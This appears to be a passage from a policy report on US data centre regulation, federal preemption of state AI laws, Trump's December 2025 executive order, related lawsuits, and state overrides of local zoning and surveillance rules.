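The bill is weak partly for constitutional reasons. Congress can regulate companies directly, but it cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. It therefore cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates (Gold, 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*). In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld similar duties in the 1978 law partly because states only had to consider the federal standards.

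Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, said the House bill did nothing meaningful about rising costs. His own bill would require the companies to finance the grid equipment they need. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the House bill to "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The House bill does not appear to have become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it without Jon Husted, its main Senate sponsor, who lost his seat in November.

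Federal regulators may affect electricity bills more than this legislation would. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued orders calling on six regional grid operators to propose changes to how they connect very large electricity users. FERC also oversees PJM's wholesale market, where data centres have raised capacity charges, which counties cannot control.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centres, which would apply even in places that want them. In June 2026 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, also endorsed a national pause. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, did not endorse it, and the idea gained little support among their colleagues, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo,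 2026).

### What Washington has done to speed up building

Presidents of both parties have promoted data centres. In January 2025 Joe Biden signed an order to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure, and said the country would not "be out-built" (Biden, in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*). Donald Trump revoked that order in July 2025 but replaced it with another that had the same aim. The new order offers faster federal permits, encourages building on old industrial sites, and directs three departments to authorise data centres on suitable federal land (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025).

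On private land, the order helps only with federal permits, so a developer still needs local zoning approval and often state permits. County zoning usually has less force on federal land. A company could therefore respond to a county's rejection by looking for a site on a nearby military base with enough power and water.

The administration's approach to AI models has been less consistent. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though the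 order disclaims one.

### How federal law overrides state and local rules

Preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places valid federal law above state law. Courts treat county and city ordinances as state law for this purpose. Preemption takes several forms:

| Form | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Congress says in a statute that it overrides state rules | A 1978 law forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services |
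| Conflict | Nobody can obey both laws, or the state's rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one | In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver could not sue under state law over a missing airbag, because federal regulators wanted carmakers to have a choice of safety devices |
| Field | Federal regulation is so complete that it leaves states no room | Radiation safety at nuclear power plants |

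States kept some control over building even in the nuclear industry. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was a proven way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities argued that federal law preempted the ban, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) because California said it was concerned about the plants' cost rather than their safety. Congress has never regulated data centres nearly as closely as nuclear power, so a developer would have little chance of defeating an ordinary moratorium by arguing federal preemption.

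Congress could change that. Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. The act leaves local governments in charge of zoning for mobile phone masts, but they may not use zoning to prohibit phone service. They must also decide applications within a reasonable time, and cannot refuse a mast because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centres might let a county decide where they are built and limit their noise, but not ban them.

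Congress would have much more trouble forcing a city to buy or keep surveillance equipment, such as plate readers, than overriding a local data centre ban. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. For the same reason, Congress could not order a police department to operate cameras.

### From a ten-year moratorium to an executive order

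In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC, but Colorado's Governor Jared Polis supported it. Senators softened the proposal by linking it to federal broadband grants. Under the final drafts, only states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million would have put that money at risk. Senators also tried to exempt laws on children's online safety. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

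In *Executive Order 14365*, issued on 11 December 2025, Trump (2025) called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard and ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws in the meantime. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an executive order instructs federal officials and generally cannot cancel a state law. But it can direct those officials to sue states, write regulations or withhold grants.

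In the order, Trump asked two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws. The draft was to leave alone child safety laws, state governments' own purchases and use of AI, and lawful state rules on AI data centres, except that it could include permitting reforms that apply generally. The disputes over data centres and police cameras therefore fall largely outside the legislation he requested. Under the permitting exception, however, a national deadline for decisions on all large construction projects, for example, could shorten a county's review of a data centre.

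These exceptions apply only to the draft legislation. Bullock notes that the child safety exception does not restrict the order's lawsuits or funding threats, and the same is true of the exception for data centres.

### What lawsuits and regulations can do

The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations. Bullock doubts this would work against many of the laws the administration dislikes, because there is little federal AI regulation for them to conflict with.

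The task force could also argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. Courts have long read Congress's power over that commerce as limiting states even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. State laws generally survive such challenges unless they deliberately favour local businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

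Bullock thinks the main state AI laws would probably pass both tests. A county's data centre moratorium should be at least as likely to pass if it applies equally to local and out-of-state developers. A rule that exempted only companies based in the state would be much easier to challenge in court.

Federal agencies can override state law by regulation only if Congress has given them the authority. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which could replace state laws such as California's SB 53. But Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI models are not telecommunications services. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, as calling attempts to stretch the FCC's powers this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

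### Threatening to withhold money

Bullock considers the funding threat the part of the order most likely to influence states. Congress created a $42.45 billion programme to extend fast internet access, and estimates suggest that more than $21 billion will be left over after states build their networks. Trump told officials to deny that money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. If all 56 states and territories in the programme shared it equally, each would have about $375 million at stake.

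The Supreme Court has allowed some conditions of this kind. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress set that condition itself, whereas the order would have an agency add a condition to money that Congress had already allocated for a different purpose.

In a similar dispute, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the Transportation Department could not make states promise to help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants. The judge held that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on grant conditions. States might find it harder to win a case over broadband money, because the programme's statute makes officials' decisions unusually difficult to challenge.

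A state might also have to wait years for a court to release the money. California and New York could probably manage without it, but a poorer rural state might drop its AI bill. The threat could therefore have the most influence on states that were not the order's main targets.

### Pressure without a court ruling

The administration took its first legal action against a state AI law in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI had sued Colorado on 9 April over its algorithmic discrimination law, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department mainly argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. It said the law made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase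 diversity.

On 27 April a judge approved an agreement to pause the dispute. xAI postponed its request for an injunction, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Polis signed the narrower replacement less than three weeks later, before any court had decided whether the original law was valid.

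The law firm Skadden attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). Federal pressure probably did not cause the repeal by itself, because legislators were already trying to amend the law before the December order.

In August 2026 the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

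Other parts of the order have moved slowly. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its list of onerous state laws by 11 March 2026. It had not done so by spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline depends on the list. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still named Colorado's original law, two months after its repeal, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

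Six months after Trump signed the order, states were passing more AI laws, though often narrower ones than they had first attempted, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026). The laws focused on chatbots used by children, AI in the workplace and the risk of catastrophes. Illinois's law on large AI developers followed in July.

### Can the new Congress pass a national law?

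The White House asked Congress on 20 March 2026 to preempt conflicting state laws, as Shaping Tomorrow's *Preemption by Other Means* (2026) recounts. In early June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that offered some federal regulation in return for preemption. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

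That wording seems aimed at the laws on large developers in California, New York and Illinois. A city's rules on plate readers or hiring software concern how people use AI, so they would probably survive. The draft is even less likely to cover a zoning ordinance, which regulates buildings.

Later that month the White House was negotiating a different deal, in which Congress would limit some state AI laws and the administration would support a children's online safety law. Negotiators had not agreed on a text by 12 June, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). That day a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI, using the kind of enforcement power that a deal might take away.

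AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, are planning bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has made protecting consumers from data centre energy costs a priority. Representative Lori Trahan plans to require outside experts to test leading models against safety standards. Committees can also make AI executives testify under oath, which does not require Trump's signature.

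New laws will be harder to pass, because Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules and can veto them. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Ratepayer Protection Act got 417 votes in the House, so a bill on electricity costs might survive a veto if the Senate were equally united. Rules on AI models have not yet had as much support. Democrats could also add such rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would be harder for Trump to veto.

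Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto could push Democrats towards a light-touch law. That is plausible, though Londono's employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, would like such a law. Democrats might instead prefer no federal law to a weak one that overrides stricter state laws.

### When states override their own counties and cities

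States created their local governments and can usually restrict them with an ordinary statute, although some state constitutions protect home-rule cities. Few states appear to have statutes written specifically to stop local data centre moratoriums, but several have broader laws that could have a similar effect.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, allows government to restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act counts preventing nuisances from data centre buildings as one such interest. A county could probably defend a noise limit more easily than a complete ban, which a developer could argue went further than necessary.

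Arkansas came closer to direct preemption in 2023, when its legislature stopped local governments from singling out cryptocurrency mines for stricter rules. These mines are warehouses full of computers and can make the same kind of noise as other data centres. After residents complained, legislators gave local governments back much of their power in 2024. The episode suggests that an override can be hard to sustain once people live next to the buildings it protects.

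After several hurricanes, Florida passed a law in 2025 that barred most local governments from making their development rules more restrictive until October 2027. The state made an exception for large data centres in 2026, when the law that gave Volusia County its 50 MW threshold confirmed that local governments keep their planning powers over data centres of that size.

Texas counties have so few powers that legislators may not need a new statute to stop them from restricting data centres. But Texas cities have zoning powers, so legislators may need a statute to overturn San Marcos's exclusion of data centres.

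States may also override local surveillance rules. In 2024 Tennessee barred local governments from limiting the lawful steps police may take to prevent and detect crime, after Memphis restricted some traffic stops. If Memphis now forbade its officers to use plate readers, the police could argue that the state law overrides the ban. The city would have a better chance if it declined to pay for the cameras. For AI software, California and Illinois have reserved much of the regulation of large developers for the state.

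### Why state preemption looks unlikely for data centres

Many states have forced cities to accept more housing. Reason magazine argues that this works because neighbours oppose new flats while state politicians tend to favour growth. It expects state overrides to work much less well for data centres, because governors have joined the local opposition. Reason generally favours fewer restrictions on building, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the obstacles.

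The November ballot results support its prediction. A legislator who voted to override local bans would have to defend that vote to a public that has opposed data centres almost everywhere it has been asked.

But opinion could change. Reason reported in September 2026 that a year earlier most people had no interest in data centres, and those who did were evenly divided. A state might also require counties to accept data centres that meet strict noise and water standards, and in return give the counties more of the tax revenue. Such a law would be easier to defend than a simple ban on local moratoriums.

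Reason still argues that data centres' best hope is federalism, the division of power among different governments. Developers can build where they are welcome and need only some counties to agree, so they have less reason to spend money persuading a legislature to overrule the rest.

### Is Washington's inaction the reason for local rules?

One useful way to test whether state and local rules exist to fill a gap left by Washington is to ask which of them would still make sense if Congress passed strong national legislation.

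Plate-reader rules pass the test best. A federal law that required a warrant for most searches and limited how long police keep records would do much of what state laws now try to do. It would also cover police in every other state, which no city can do alone. But Border Patrol has searched local plate records, and the Justice Department supported Norfolk in defending its cameras. Some cities are therefore trying to protect their residents from federal agencies as well as make up for a missing federal law.

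The account also fits the state laws on large AI developers. Congress has not passed binding safety rules for advanced models, and the June draft would have replaced existing state laws on catastrophic risk with a federal duty. The Anthropic episode shows that federal officials can still act quickly against a particular model, but there are no public rules that let companies and residents know in advance what the government will do.

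A gap in federal AI regulation does not explain local zoning rules well. Local governments had been zoning land for about a century, with federal encouragement, before AI data centres arrived. A national AI safety law would not address cooling-fan noise in Monterey Park, so residents would still want to decide what gets built there. Washington has also promoted data centres. Many local restrictions are better understood as resistance to that policy, or as ordinary land-use decisions, than as a substitute for federal regulation.

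Electricity falls somewhere in between. If FERC and PJM changed how data centres affect capacity charges, opponents in the mid-Atlantic would lose one of their best arguments, but they would still have those about noise, water and farmland.

Worry about AI itself may also explain some of the opposition. People uneasy about AI may be able to vote on a data centre, even though they have no vote on which models a company releases. Sanders openly connects concern about AI with opposition to data centres. But few local moratoriums mention the dangers of AI models, and most cite land use, power or water. It is hard to tell how many voters would object less to data centres if Congress regulated AI.

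### Local experiments or a national standard?

The best argument for leaving these choices to states and cities is that nobody yet knows which rules work. In *Ross*, Justice Neil Gorsuch defended states' freedom to try "novel social and economic experiments". When one county's ordinance fails, its neighbours can avoid the same mistake, whereas a bad national law affects everyone and is harder to repeal. Local conditions also differ, so a desert county has good reason to worry about the water used in evaporative cooling, while a county beside a large river may not.

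But state and local rules are useful as experiments only if somebody measures the results. Retention periods for licence plate records differ widely between states, so researchers should be able to test whether keeping records longer helps police solve more crimes. They would need comparable figures on searches and solved cases, but police departments do not publish these consistently. Many data centre pauses also end before anyone can see the effect of the rules that follow.

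The best argument against a patchwork of AI laws is the cost of complying with all of them. Trump's order says that start-ups suffer most from this. That concern is reasonable for rules on hiring software, which small companies also sell, but it is a weak objection to state laws that target the largest developers and place few duties on small companies.

The cost of complying with many different rules is also a weaker objection to local zoning than to state AI laws. A developer building in one county has to follow only that county's zoning, even if other counties have different rules, while a company that offers one AI model nationwide may have to follow every state's law at the same time.

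The patchwork of rules on plate readers mainly hurts the public, because a driver's records are only as safe as the weakest rules of any agency that holds a copy. A federal minimum standard could deal with this and still let states set stricter limits, as New Hampshire does by deleting its records after three minutes. The proposals to preempt state AI laws would instead stop states from going further than the federal rules, even if they thought those rules were too weak.
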